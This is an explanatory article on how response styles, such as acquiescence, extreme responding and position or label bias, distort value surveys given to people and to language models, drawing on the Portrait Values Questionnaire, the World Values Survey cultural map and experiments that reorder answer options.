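# How much of a language model's measured values is response style

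## How are a model's values surveyed, and what is a response style?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from huge collections of text to produce text. People ask these chatbots for advice, and researchers want to know what values the advice reflects. Researchers commonly take a questionnaire that psychologists or sociologists wrote for people, put its questions in the model's prompt, and interpret the answers as they would a person's.

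"Values" has a fairly settled meaning in this work. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, describes them as beliefs about desirable goals that hold across situations. People rank their values by importance, and the relative importance of those values guides action.

A respondent's rating on a survey depends on more than the question. Some people choose the ends of any scale, and some agree with nearly every statement they read. Survey researchers call a tendency to use a response scale in a certain way, regardless of an item's content, a response style. Models can have response styles too, and a researcher who overlooks them will report them as values.

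### From a portrait to a value score

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to measure the values in his theory of basic values. Each item briefly describes a person, and respondents rate how similar that person is to them. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and conflicting values such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) on opposite sides. A later version divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values.

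The portrait "It is important to him to have a good time" measures hedonism in the PVQ-RR, the revised, 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave it to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Their simplest prompt told the model to rate how much each person described was like it, from 1 to 6, without explaining. The prompt listed all 57 portraits together, and the model returned a string of numbers.

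Suppose the model answers 4 for the portrait of a man who wants a good time. The researchers average that 4 with the answers to the other two hedonism portraits. If those are 3 and 5, the raw score is 4.0. They then centre the score by subtracting the average of all the answers in that conversation. If that average is 4.5, the centred score for hedonism is −0.5, which makes it a little less important than the model's other values. In the comparison data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, the corresponding scores are +0.23 for hedonism, +0.79 for caring for people close to oneself and −1.40 for dominance over others.

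Each of the nineteen values has three portraits. Researchers combine the nineteen into ten broader values. Benevolence, for example, consists of caring and dependability. The 21-item version in the European Social Survey measures only the ten broader values, with three portraits for universalism and two for each of the others.

Four of the six response options in the PVQ-RR express some likeness: 1 means "not like me at all" and 2 "not like me", but 3 already means "a little like me". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that people in pretests used the positive side more, and that the extra options let them make finer distinctions there. In the European Social Survey the numbers run the other way. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale, lists 1 as "very much like me" and recommends reversing the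 answers before averaging. A person reading the labels may hardly notice the difference, but a model that leans towards low numbers could seem to reject the values described in the PVQ-RR and endorse them in the European Social Survey.

Researchers also differ in what they ask the model to do. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, had four models rate how well each statement matched the personality their creators wanted them to have. That question is about the designers' intentions, so researchers can use the same 57 portraits and still ask different questions.

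### From an opinion to a place on the map

The World Values Survey (WVS) asks samples of people in about 120 countries and territories about religion, politics, family and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a cultural map with two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives.

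Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on this map. One of the ten questions is "How justifiable do you think homosexuality is?", with answers from 1 (never) to 10 (always). For most of the models, the researchers first set a role: "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They then gave the question, the scale and an instruction to reply with only a number. They repeated this with ten versions of the role, using phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen".

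Getting from the number to the map takes several steps:

1. Subtract the average human answer to that question and divide by the standard deviation of the human answers. If the human average were 5 and the standard deviation 3.5 (invented figures), an answer of 10 would become 1.43.
2. Multiply by the question's weight on each axis and add up the results for all ten questions. The weights come from a principal component analysis of the human data, a method that finds the combinations of answers on which people differ most. The two combinations behind the map account for 39% of the variation.
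3. Rescale the two sums, PC1 and PC2, to the map's units: 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 for survival versus self-expression, and 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 for traditional versus secular.
4. Average over the ten versions of the role.

With an invented weight of 0.3, the answer of 10 would move the model 0.78 units towards self-expression and an answer of 7 would move it 0.31, so single answers matter. According to the list of markers in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), questions about happiness, trust, petitions, homosexuality and national goals contribute mainly to the survival versus self-expression axis. The other five cover God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities children should learn. Using this procedure, Tao and colleagues found that all five models were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, with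 GPT-4o nearest to Finland.

### Formats, keys and styles

The PVQ portraits and the homosexuality question are Likert items, on which the respondent rates one statement at a time on an ordered scale. A respondent can rate every statement highly on Likert items, but has to choose between statements or actions on a forced-choice item. Some of the map's ten questions are forced-choice. In one, the respondent picks the two most important of four aims for the country, which include maintaining order and protecting freedom of speech.

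Likert items are either forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates more of the trait, or reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) has an appreciation of beauty scale that includes both kinds. "Feel it's important to live in a world of beauty" is forward-keyed, and "Fail to notice beauty until others comment on it" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, so a 2 on a 1-to-5 scale becomes a 4.

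In this invented answer sheet, five respondents rate four statements about tradition from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Statements A and B are forward-keyed ("Family customs are worth keeping"), and C and D are reverse-keyed ("Old customs mostly get in the way"). All five respondents have the same mild fondness for tradition.

| Respondent's style | A | B | C | D | Score from A and B only | Score from all four |
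|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Acquiescence | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Extreme responding | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Midpoint responding | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Position bias (always the first option) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. It adds a point to every answer on the sheet, and the reverse-keyed statements cancel this effect. Reverse-keying doesn't correct for extreme responding, the preference for the end points of a scale, or midpoint responding, the preference for the middle. Position bias means favouring an option because of its place in the list. If the list had started with "agree strongly", the last row would have been all fives. Label bias means favouring a particular letter or number. Response bias is a style's consistent pull towards one end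 of the scale or one labelled option.

Socially desirable responding means giving the answers that make the respondent look good. It fits less neatly in the table because it depends on what the statement says. Someone eager to please a traditionalist interviewer might well answer 5, 5, 1, 1, the same as the extreme responder.

High numbers on the questions behind the cultural map also count towards opposing values. A 10 on homosexuality counts towards self-expression and a 10 on the importance of God towards tradition, while the highest number on the happiness question, 4, means "not at all happy" and counts towards survival. The effects of a habit of picking large numbers would therefore partly cancel out. But Inglehart and Welzel chose the questions to capture differences between countries, so any balance seems accidental.

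### Value, style and noise

In words, then:

recorded answer = value + style + noise

A survey answer can be treated as the sum of value, style and noise. Value is the part that depends on what the item is about, style is the steady part that comes from how the respondent uses the scale, and noise is whatever changes when one asks the same thing again in the same way. The sum is a simplification, since extreme responding stretches answers apart rather than adding a fixed amount to them. It also assumes that there is a value to find. Rozen and colleagues doubt this for models under the plain prompt, where the answers either barely varied from run to run or disagreed across portraits of the same value.

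An artifact here is the part of a score that would change if the format changed but the content did not. Listing the options with "very much like me" first instead of last changes only the format, so any resulting shift in the score is an artifact. Schwartz reports a different kind of shift. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" in the item on national aims, the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. That may be a serious flaw in the item, but it isn't an artifact, because replacing prices with jobs changed the content.

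Noise is the easiest of the three to deal with. Tao and colleagues made the answers nearly repeatable by setting the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, to zero. This does not remove a response style. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the same ten questions and found that four of them, including GPT-4o, always answered 10 on homosexuality. That could reflect a firm position or a tendency to choose the end of the scale, and repeating the question would not help us tell which.

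Nguyen and Ahmad also measured how much answers varied across ten random seeds and across thirty rewordings of the instructions, and compared the total with the spread between models. The variation was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, which is a good reason for caution about a model's exact coordinates on the map. The comparison is an incomplete test for response style, though, because it treats the spread between models as the cultural signal. If one model steadily prefers high numbers and another low ones, the difference between their styles counts as signal.

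### What an artifact can distort

A value survey can report the level of one value ("benevolence is 5.5 out of 6"), the ranking of values within a model, or the differences between models. An artifact can distort one of these without affecting another. For example, three models with identical values might answer on the PVQ's scale from 1 to 6 with different response biases. Model A has no bias, model B has a constant upward bias of half a point, and model C has a constant upward bias of two points.

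| Value | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Self-direction | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Power | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Every score in B is off by half a point, but the ranking of the values and the distances between them are correct. Comparing B with A is misleading, because B appears to hold every value more strongly, although the example gives both models the same values. If both had the same pull, the comparison would correctly show no difference. In model C, the ranking is also affected, because benevolence would have scored 7 but the scale ends at 6, so it ties with a value that is actually a full point lower.

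Survey researchers rely on the same distinction when they change a questionnaire. The European Social Survey now has a shorter values scale for people who fill in the form themselves. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* warns that old and new scores are not directly comparable, because the items differ in both content and format. It predicts that the relative importance of the values will stay largely stable, but there were no data yet to check this.

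A model's average ratings can be hard to interpret. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the 40-item PVQ to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. ChatGPT gave the highest average ratings in all four groups of values, including groups that the theory treats as opposed. This may reflect the importance it gives those values, or only a tendency to rate every item higher. A uniform tendency is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's results, because its ratings dropped especially far for power and achievement, although the estimate of that extra drop is very uncertain. DeepSeek also wrote that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions, which suggests another explanation for its ratings.

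Reverse-keyed items would help test whether ChatGPT's high ratings come from acquiescence. If they do, ChatGPT should also claim some likeness to a man who does not care about having a good time. The PVQ has no such portrait. All 21 items that GESIS prints describe someone who values something, and the PVQ-RR follows the same pattern. A tendency to agree and actually holding the value would therefore both raise the rating, so the items cannot distinguish between them. GESIS recommends correcting the scores by centring, which treats a respondent's average answer as a matter of scale use and subtracts it.

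## What did survey research find about response styles across cultures?

Centring assumes that people have habitual ways of using a rating scale. Survey researchers have argued since the 1940s about whether they do, how to tell these habits from opinions, and whether to correct for them. Much of the evidence comes from comparing countries, because a difference in average ratings between Japan and the United States means little if the two populations use the scale differently.

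### From guessing to yea-saying

The psychologist Lee Cronbach described the problem in two papers on "response sets", in 1946 and 1950. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, recounts that researchers at first understood acquiescence as a difference in how readily people agree when they are unsure of the answer. On a true-false test, for example, a student who writes "true" whenever unsure will do well if most of the statements are true.

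In 1960 Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston treated agreement as a personality variable in their paper on "yeasayers and naysayers". According to a 2013 literature review by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, *Response Styles in Survey Research*, they found that people who agree more are also more impulsive and extraverted. The tendency to agree was a problem for the authoritarianism scales of the time, which scored every item in the same direction, so anyone who agreed with everything scored as authoritarian. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* reports that agreement was a major factor on those scales but not on the MMPI, a clinical personality inventory. It attributes this to the one-way scoring and to ambiguous items that leave respondents uncertain.

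Leonard Rorer attacked the idea of response styles in "The Great Response-Style Myth" (1965). According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), which argues against the critics, their main point was that different measures of acquiescence hardly correlate. If some people were yea-sayers, they should say yea on every questionnaire. The reply was that acquiescence correlates with other variables, so a finding from a scale with all its items worded in the same direction could reflect either the trait being measured or acquiescence. Balancing the scale lets researchers rule out acquiescence. That is a good argument for balanced scales, but it doesn't show that yea-sayers exist.

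Later evidence is more direct. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which respondents kept the same response style for one year and, in the case of acquiescence, for four years. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different Styles, Different Times*, found that people answer faster when the answer matches their style, as one would expect if the style were a real disposition.

Still, Rorer seems to have been partly right about acquiescence. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) gave 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups both agree-disagree statements and the 21 portraits of the short Portrait Values Questionnaire. People who agreed with many statements were hardly more likely than others to see themselves in the portraits. But people who gave extreme answers in one format tended to give them in the other too.

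### Telling a habit from an opinion

To measure acquiescence, researchers look for agreement that no opinion could explain.

Researchers can measure acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, with scales that balance positively and negatively worded items. Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, paired positively and negatively worded items with similar content and counted how often a respondent agreed with both. Researchers can also average all the answers before reversing the scores of the negatively worded items. The opinions then roughly cancel out, so a high average suggests acquiescence.

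However, good reversed items are hard to write, and respondents may not see an item and its reversal as opposites. *Cultural Differences in Response Styles* gives the example of "outgoing" and "shy". Someone who tolerates contradiction may sincerely agree with both, and the researcher would wrongly count that as yea-saying.

The representative indicators method measures response style without reversed items. The researcher picks statements on unrelated subjects, so that no single opinion would lead a person to agree with all of them, and counts each kind of answer. In *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study*, Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017) chose sets of 12 weakly related items from 83 in a survey of mothers and adolescents. Their acquiescence index is two points for each 5 plus one for each 4, with the total divided by the number of items. Their extremity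 index is the share of answers that are 1s or 5s. A mother who gives three 5s, four 4s, four 3s and one 1 would score (6 + 4) / 12 = 0.83 on acquiescence and 4 / 12 = 0.33 on extremity.

Measures of response style depend a good deal on the choice of items. If most of the items concerned the family, a mother devoted to her family would look like a yea-sayer, someone who tends to agree whatever the item says. Mayer (2015), in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Bias using Ipsatization and Response Style Indicators*, warns that averaging over a whole questionnaire mixes content and style in this way.

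A third approach builds a style factor into a statistical model of the answers. In a simplified form, with a as the weight of the trait:

forward-keyed answer = average + a × trait + style + noise

reverse-keyed answer = average − a × trait + style + noise

When two items measure the same trait but are worded in opposite directions, the trait pushes the answers apart and acquiescence pushes them in the same direction. Adding the answers cancels the trait, and subtracting them cancels acquiescence. A factor model separates the two across many items at once, using weights estimated from the data.

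The same technique can isolate other tendencies. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) included a factor for "halo", the tendency to describe oneself favourably. Halo strongly influenced the American answers. After correcting for it, the Japanese respondents scored higher than the Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience. Halo depends on how flattering an item is, so it is closer to socially desirable responding than to acquiescence.

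These methods don't always agree. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a comparison in which acquiescence measured with separate, representative items correlated only weakly with acquiescence measured from the survey's own items, which is consistent with Rorer's argument. For extreme responding, the correlation was moderate to strong. They recommend using separate, representative items, with 10 to 14 per style in studies devoted to response styles, and more than one method where possible.

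### Which countries answer differently

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, compared eleventh-grade students in four countries. The students answered 57 items about school, family and themselves on seven-point scales.

| Students | Number | Average midpoint answers | Average answers at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 944 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
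| Taiwan | 1,357 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| Canada | 687 | 12.7 | 12.9 |
| United States | 2,174 | 11.7 | 15.0 |

Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than American and Canadian students did. The Americans chose extreme answers more often than the other groups, while the Canadians chose them about as often as the East Asians. Within Japan, Taiwan and the United States, students who endorsed individualism used the ends of the scale somewhat more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.24.

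Anne-Wil Harzing found larger contrasts in a 2006 survey of 26 countries, which she summarises in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint answers. Southern European and most Latin American countries showed more acquiescence than northern and western European ones. Within Asia, respondents in China and Hong Kong avoided the ends of the scale, while those in India and Malaysia used them often.

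In 2004 the psychologist Peter Smith reanalysed seven published surveys, each covering at least 34 nations. He estimated a nation's acquiescence by adding up its average answers to conceptually unrelated items. Six of the seven sets of estimates correlated substantially with one another, mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, even though the surveys had used different questions and different people. The exception came from a survey that asked people to describe others in their society. None of the seven surveys included reverse-keyed items, so Smith could not rule out that people in some nations really did agree with more of what the surveys asked about.

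Researchers have had less success explaining these patterns. Many use country scores from Geert Hofstede's survey of IBM employees in 40 countries, which cover dimensions such as individualism and power distance (the acceptance of unequal power). Johnson and colleagues analysed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 nations and found more extreme responding where power distance was high. They found more acquiescence where power distance was low, but that result rests on only ten nations. Harzing found more acquiescence where power distance was high, as did *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, which covered 236,089 consumers in 30 countries. Most of this evidence favours a positive link between power distance and acquiescence.

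Collectivism, or putting the group's goals before one's own, predicts acquiescence more consistently. But Smith and colleagues found in 2016 that the pattern depends on the type of questionnaire. Acquiescence with agree-disagree statements was higher in cultures that favour harmony and similarity to others, but with Schwartz's portraits it was higher in cultures that favour self-reliance and consistency. Schwartz's format therefore changes which cultures acquiesce more, but doesn't eliminate acquiescence.

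### How much of the difference is style

The published percentages are shares of different things. Smith and colleagues found that 25–28% of the variation in response style lies between cultural groups, so most of it is among people in the same group. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study in which country characteristics explained 63% of the country-level variation in acquiescence and 75% in extreme responding. None of these percentages is the share of an attitude or value score that comes from style.

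Mayer and Siegenthaler measured family values with statements such as "Children should obey their parents". Before correction, cultural group accounted for 23% of the variance in mothers' scores, and Indonesian mothers averaged 4.70 out of 5 against 3.90 for German mothers. Controlling for response style reduced the share of variance explained by cultural group to between 8% and 15%, depending on the method. Among adolescents it fell less, from 23% to between 15% and 19%. If the corrections removed only style, style accounted for between about a sixth and about two thirds of the apparent cultural difference.

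Most groups kept roughly their place in the ranking, and German mothers were last under every method. But Russian mothers moved from joint eleventh of 16 groups to first when the researchers also divided by the spread of the answers. Response style may not affect the general ranking much, even when it changes a particular country's position.

Chen and colleagues reached a much more reassuring conclusion, that response style had little effect on most of their comparisons between countries. To remove extreme responding, they merged the three points on each side of the midpoint, which left a three-point scale. They then dropped the midpoint answers, which left two points. Country accounted for an average of 20% of the variance on the original scale, 22% on the three-point scale and 20% on the two-point scale. The comparisons between East Asian and American students hardly changed. Between the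 United States and Canada, where the original differences were smaller, about ten of 27 significant differences disappeared.

The two results are compatible because the corrections address different response styles. Merging answers 5, 6 and 7 removes the difference between mild and strong agreement, but someone who tends to agree with any statement is still counted as agreeing. Chen and colleagues' data therefore don't show that acquiescence is harmless. Their result also depended on large differences between the groups, typically a third to half of a standard deviation.

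Response style can also distort the correlations between scales, and an average can hide this. In *Response styles in marketing research*, Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001) studied consumers in 11 European Union countries. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that correcting for style reduced the correlation between concern for health and ethnocentrism from 0.28 to 0.02. There is no obvious reason for health-conscious people to be more ethnocentric, and the correlation apparently came almost entirely from style. The more plausible correlation between concern for health and concern for quality fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

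Baumgartner and Steenkamp also found that the size of the bias depends on the proportion of reverse-scored items and on how far the average answer lies from the midpoint of the scale. If most people answer 4 out of 5, extreme responding turns many 4s into 5s and raises the average, while if most answer 2, it lowers the average. Near the midpoint, the two effects largely cancel.

Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*, estimated the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, by pooling national averages on 18 measures, from anxiety to trust in an employer's fairness. If a country's people tend to agree with everything, its averages should be high on all the measures. The average correlation between measures was 0.096, which the researchers call small but consistent. Under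 a simple model in which two measures share only response style, and share it equally, their correlation equals the proportion of variance due to style, so style would account for about a tenth of the variance between countries. This estimate is rough because some of the measures, such as anxiety and self-esteem, are related in content, which would raise or lower the correlation.

### Error, or part of the culture?

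The case for treating response style as error is strongest where style changes with the circumstances of the survey, because people's values presumably stay the same. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, people acquiesce more and give more extreme answers by telephone than on paper or online, and they use the midpoint more when they answer in a second language. The reviewers also describe a study of gender and passive leadership, which found that an accepted difference between men and women was spurious once the researcher accounted for women's greater use of the end points.

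Some researchers argue that acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, comes from the culture itself. Where people value harmony, contradicting a statement may feel impolite, so agreeing with it expresses that value. Removing acquiescence from a measure of collectivism would then also remove some of the collectivism, which Smith and colleagues call overcorrection.

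Some direct evidence supports a cultural cause. *Cultural Differences in Response Styles* examines dialectical thinking, a tolerance of contradictory beliefs that is more common in East Asia. Its first study compared 4,835 people's answers to a ten-item self-esteem questionnaire. Japanese students chose the midpoint for 2.7 items on average, compared with 1.2 for North Americans of European heritage. But the Japanese students also reported lower self-esteem, with scores near the middle of the scale, so their midpoint answers could simply have been accurate.

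The second study therefore used 26 personality items on which students of East Asian and European heritage in Canada had the same average score. The East Asian group still chose the midpoint more often, an average of 4.9 times compared with 3.9 for the European group. Once the researchers took dialectical thinking into account, cultural background no longer significantly predicted midpoint responding. This fits the idea that dialectical thinking leads people to choose the midpoint, but a study of 158 students that measured everything at one time can't establish the cause.

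Fischer and colleagues also found signs that a country's average rating across all of Schwartz's values reflects more than response style. In countries with a higher average, employees tended to feel more social pressure to stay with their employer, with a correlation of 0.70. Acquiescence on both questionnaires may explain some of this correlation, but the researchers suspect that a high average also reflects stronger motivation in general. If so, centring the ratings would remove differences in motivation along with response style.

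Asking what the score is for resolves much of this dispute. A tendency to agree can be a lasting part of someone's character and still add error to a measure of their conscientiousness. The difficult cases are traits that themselves encourage agreement, such as a concern for harmony. For these, Smith and colleagues recommend a factor model that corrects for acquiescence while allowing it to correlate with the trait. The World Values Survey makes no adjustment for acquiescence, which implicitly treats it as part of the values.

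### Compared with whom?

Ratings can mislead even when two people use the scale in the same way, because people judge themselves against those around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* In their example, men average 5 feet 8 inches in culture A and 6 feet in culture B. A man of 5 feet 9 in culture A feels a little tall, while a man of 5 feet 11 in culture B feels a little short. If both answered "Are you tall?" on a survey, the shorter man would give himself the higher rating.

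Unlike a response style, the reference-group effect depends on the content of the question, so balanced keying cannot correct it. A man who is tall for his culture will agree that he is tall and disagree that he is short, and both answers raise his height score. Anchoring vignettes address this by having everyone rate the same fictional people.

Heine and colleagues noted that cultural experts agreed East Asians are more collectivistic than North Americans, but questionnaire ratings of traits, attitudes and values did not show this. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with. Collectivism also differed more between people from different cultural backgrounds living in the same country, who presumably judge themselves by more similar standards, than between people in different countries.

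The experiment with comparison groups is the best of this evidence because it doesn't depend on the experts being right. The experts could share a stereotype, and Replication Index notes that personality surveys have generally failed to support national stereotypes. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* compares both reputations and self-reports with behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness. Across countries, the predictors correlated strongly with each nation's reputation for conscientiousness, but not with how conscientious people said they were. This casts doubt on the self-reports, though people may also infer a nation's character from its visible wealth and efficiency. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* suggests that response style explains part of the puzzling ranking.

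A more recent challenge to the reference group effect uses social status. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average self-rated status should be about the same in rich and poor countries. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* finds a strong positive correlation between self-rated status and national wealth in two large international surveys. This rules out the extreme version of the effect, in which people compare themselves only with compatriots, at least for status. A weaker version could still shrink the differences between countries. Status may also be unusually easy to compare across borders, since people in poor countries can see on television how people in rich ones live, while it is harder to observe how dutiful or independent foreigners are.

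## How much do the order and labels of the answer options change a model's answers?

The order of the options on a questionnaire affects people's answers as well as models'. People tend to favour options near the top of a written list (primacy) and the last options they hear when an interviewer reads the list aloud (recency). One explanation is that many respondents save effort by settling for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which tests how well models imitate the answers of demographic groups, describes these effects in people as generally modest. In the models it tested, reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale.

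Models can also favour an option because of the letter or number in front of it. This is partly because of how researchers record the answer. They often end the prompt with "Answer:" and, instead of letting the model write a reply, look at the probabilities it gives to the next token (a letter, word or piece of a word). If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, they rescale the two to 0.75 and 0.25 and treat those as the model's answer. A model that is likely to write "A" after "Answer:" regardless of the question will then seem to prefer whichever option is labelled A.

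### Telling a position from a letter

In an ordinary list, the option labelled A is also the first option. A model that always picks A therefore gives the same answers as a model that always picks the first option, even if the researcher swaps the text of the options. Their answers differ only when the first option has a label other than A, as in this invented question about keeping an old custom or trying something new.

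| List shown to the model | Answer if it always picks A | Answer if it always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|
| A. Old custom, B. Something new | Old custom | Old custom |
| A. Something new, B. Old custom | Something new | Something new |
| B. Old custom, A. Something new | Something new | Old custom |
| B. Something new, A. Old custom | Old custom | Something new |

Another test is to remove the letters and have the model reply with the text of the option. Any remaining effect of order must then come from position.

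Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied 20 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They concluded that the letters labeling the options were the main problem, because the models gave some letters a higher probability regardless of the options' content. The position of an option also mattered, but its effect was less regular and varied by model and task.

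Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, separately shuffled the letters and positions of answer options in survey questions and collected 3,000 responses for each model and question. On most questions, the models favored both certain letters and certain positions. The preference for a letter was more common and shrank less as models got larger.

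The researchers suspected that models favoured the label A because so many English sentences begin with the word "A". To check, they replaced the label B with I, which begins even more sentences, and the small models switched to favouring I. They then tried letters that are about equally common, such as R, S and N. Label bias became somewhat less frequent, but position bias increased substantially. Without a strong letter cue, the models apparently relied more on the order, so choosing neutral labels doesn't remove the bias.

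*Prompt Architecture Induces Methodological Artifacts in Large Language Models* reports that the order and labels of the options both biased GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 when the models judged how similar things were. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not remove the biases.

### Forty-three models take the census

The main experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. The 43 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers measured each model's tendency to pick the option labelled A:

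A-bias = (probability of picking A, averaged over the possible orders of the answers) − 1/k

Each answer appears as option A equally often, so a model that responds only to content should pick A 1/k of the time, where k is the number of options. A model that picks A 80% of the time on a two-option question has an A-bias of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training models to follow instructions did not noticeably reduce it.

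When the researchers asked GPT-2 the census question about a person's sex, reversing the two options could make the model appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men. An effect of option order could therefore look like information about the model.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders and calculated their normalised entropy, which is 0 if a respondent always gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally likely. In the US population, entropy is close to 1 for the question about sex, where answers are split almost evenly, and lower for the question about giving birth in the past year, where most people answer "no". The base models, which were not trained to follow instructions, had an entropy of about 1 on every question. Entropy varied more between questions for instruction-tuned models, but even GPT-4, the closest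 to the census, was nearer to the census than to a uniform split on only six of the 25 questions.

The researchers found much the same even split on opinion surveys, including questions from the World Values Survey, as on questions about sex and health insurance, which don't apply to a language model. They also used this pattern to explain an earlier finding by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues that base models' opinions most resemble those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Among the income, political and religious groups in that survey, these groups' answers were closest to an even split, so a model that answered at random would resemble them too.

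Averaging also removed most of the differences between models, which suggests that comparisons between models are especially vulnerable.

These results come from next-token probabilities, and a model's written answers may be steadier. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares the two and concludes that instruction-tuned models are more robust than earlier tests implied.

*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models before and after instruction tuning on 1,235 opinion questions, each with five rewordings of the scale and six orders of the options. The base models favoured early options, were sensitive to the labels, and sometimes moved to the opposite end of the scale on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half. When the options came in random order, the tuned models were more consistent without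 labels than with them, which fits the view that labels cause much of the inconsistency.

### Nine models and 167,400 interviews

The most detailed test with value questions is *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025). It used 62 questions from the World Values Survey, on subjects such as trust, confidence in institutions and what is morally justifiable, to test nine instruction-tuned models from 2024 or earlier. The smallest model was Llama 3.2 1B, and the largest included Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

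Each prompt contained one question, its options and an instruction to reply only with the label of one option. The researchers made ten kinds of change to the prompts. One, changing the number of options to odd or even, needed two versions, so there were 12 conditions including the original. With 25 repetitions each, there were 9 × 62 × 12 × 25 = 167,400 simulated interviews.

The table shows the percentage of questions on which a model's answers had exactly the same distribution as with the original prompt. The second column is the simple average of the nine models.

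| Change to the prompt | Nine models | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question paraphrased and options reversed | 28 | 24 | 44 | 10 |
| Question paraphrased | 36 | 55 | 66 | 16 |
| Options reversed | 37 | 69 | 50 | 8 |
| Even number of options | 40 | 55 | 60 | 27 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 40 | 66 | 58 | 23 |
| Typos with random characters | 41 | 68 | 52 | 32 |
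| Letters swapped within words | 50 | 73 | 76 | 31 |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 50 | 60 | 58 | 32 |
| Added plea not to refuse | 52 | 74 | 82 | 35 |
| "Don't know" removed | 54 | 76 | 73 | 39 |

This measure is strict, since one different answer in 25 is enough to fail it. It also doesn't separate the effects of changing the prompt from random variation. Llama 3.2 1B often changed its answer when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so it would have failed on many questions even if they had changed nothing. By this measure, reversing the options (37%) is hardly more disruptive than adding random typos (41%).

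All nine models chose the original first option more often when the order was reversed and it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, with a median of 82%. The largest was for Llama 3.1 8B, which chose the option about 21 times as often. These increases are relative, so a model that rarely chose the option in the original order can have a very large percentage increase even if only a small share of its answers changed.

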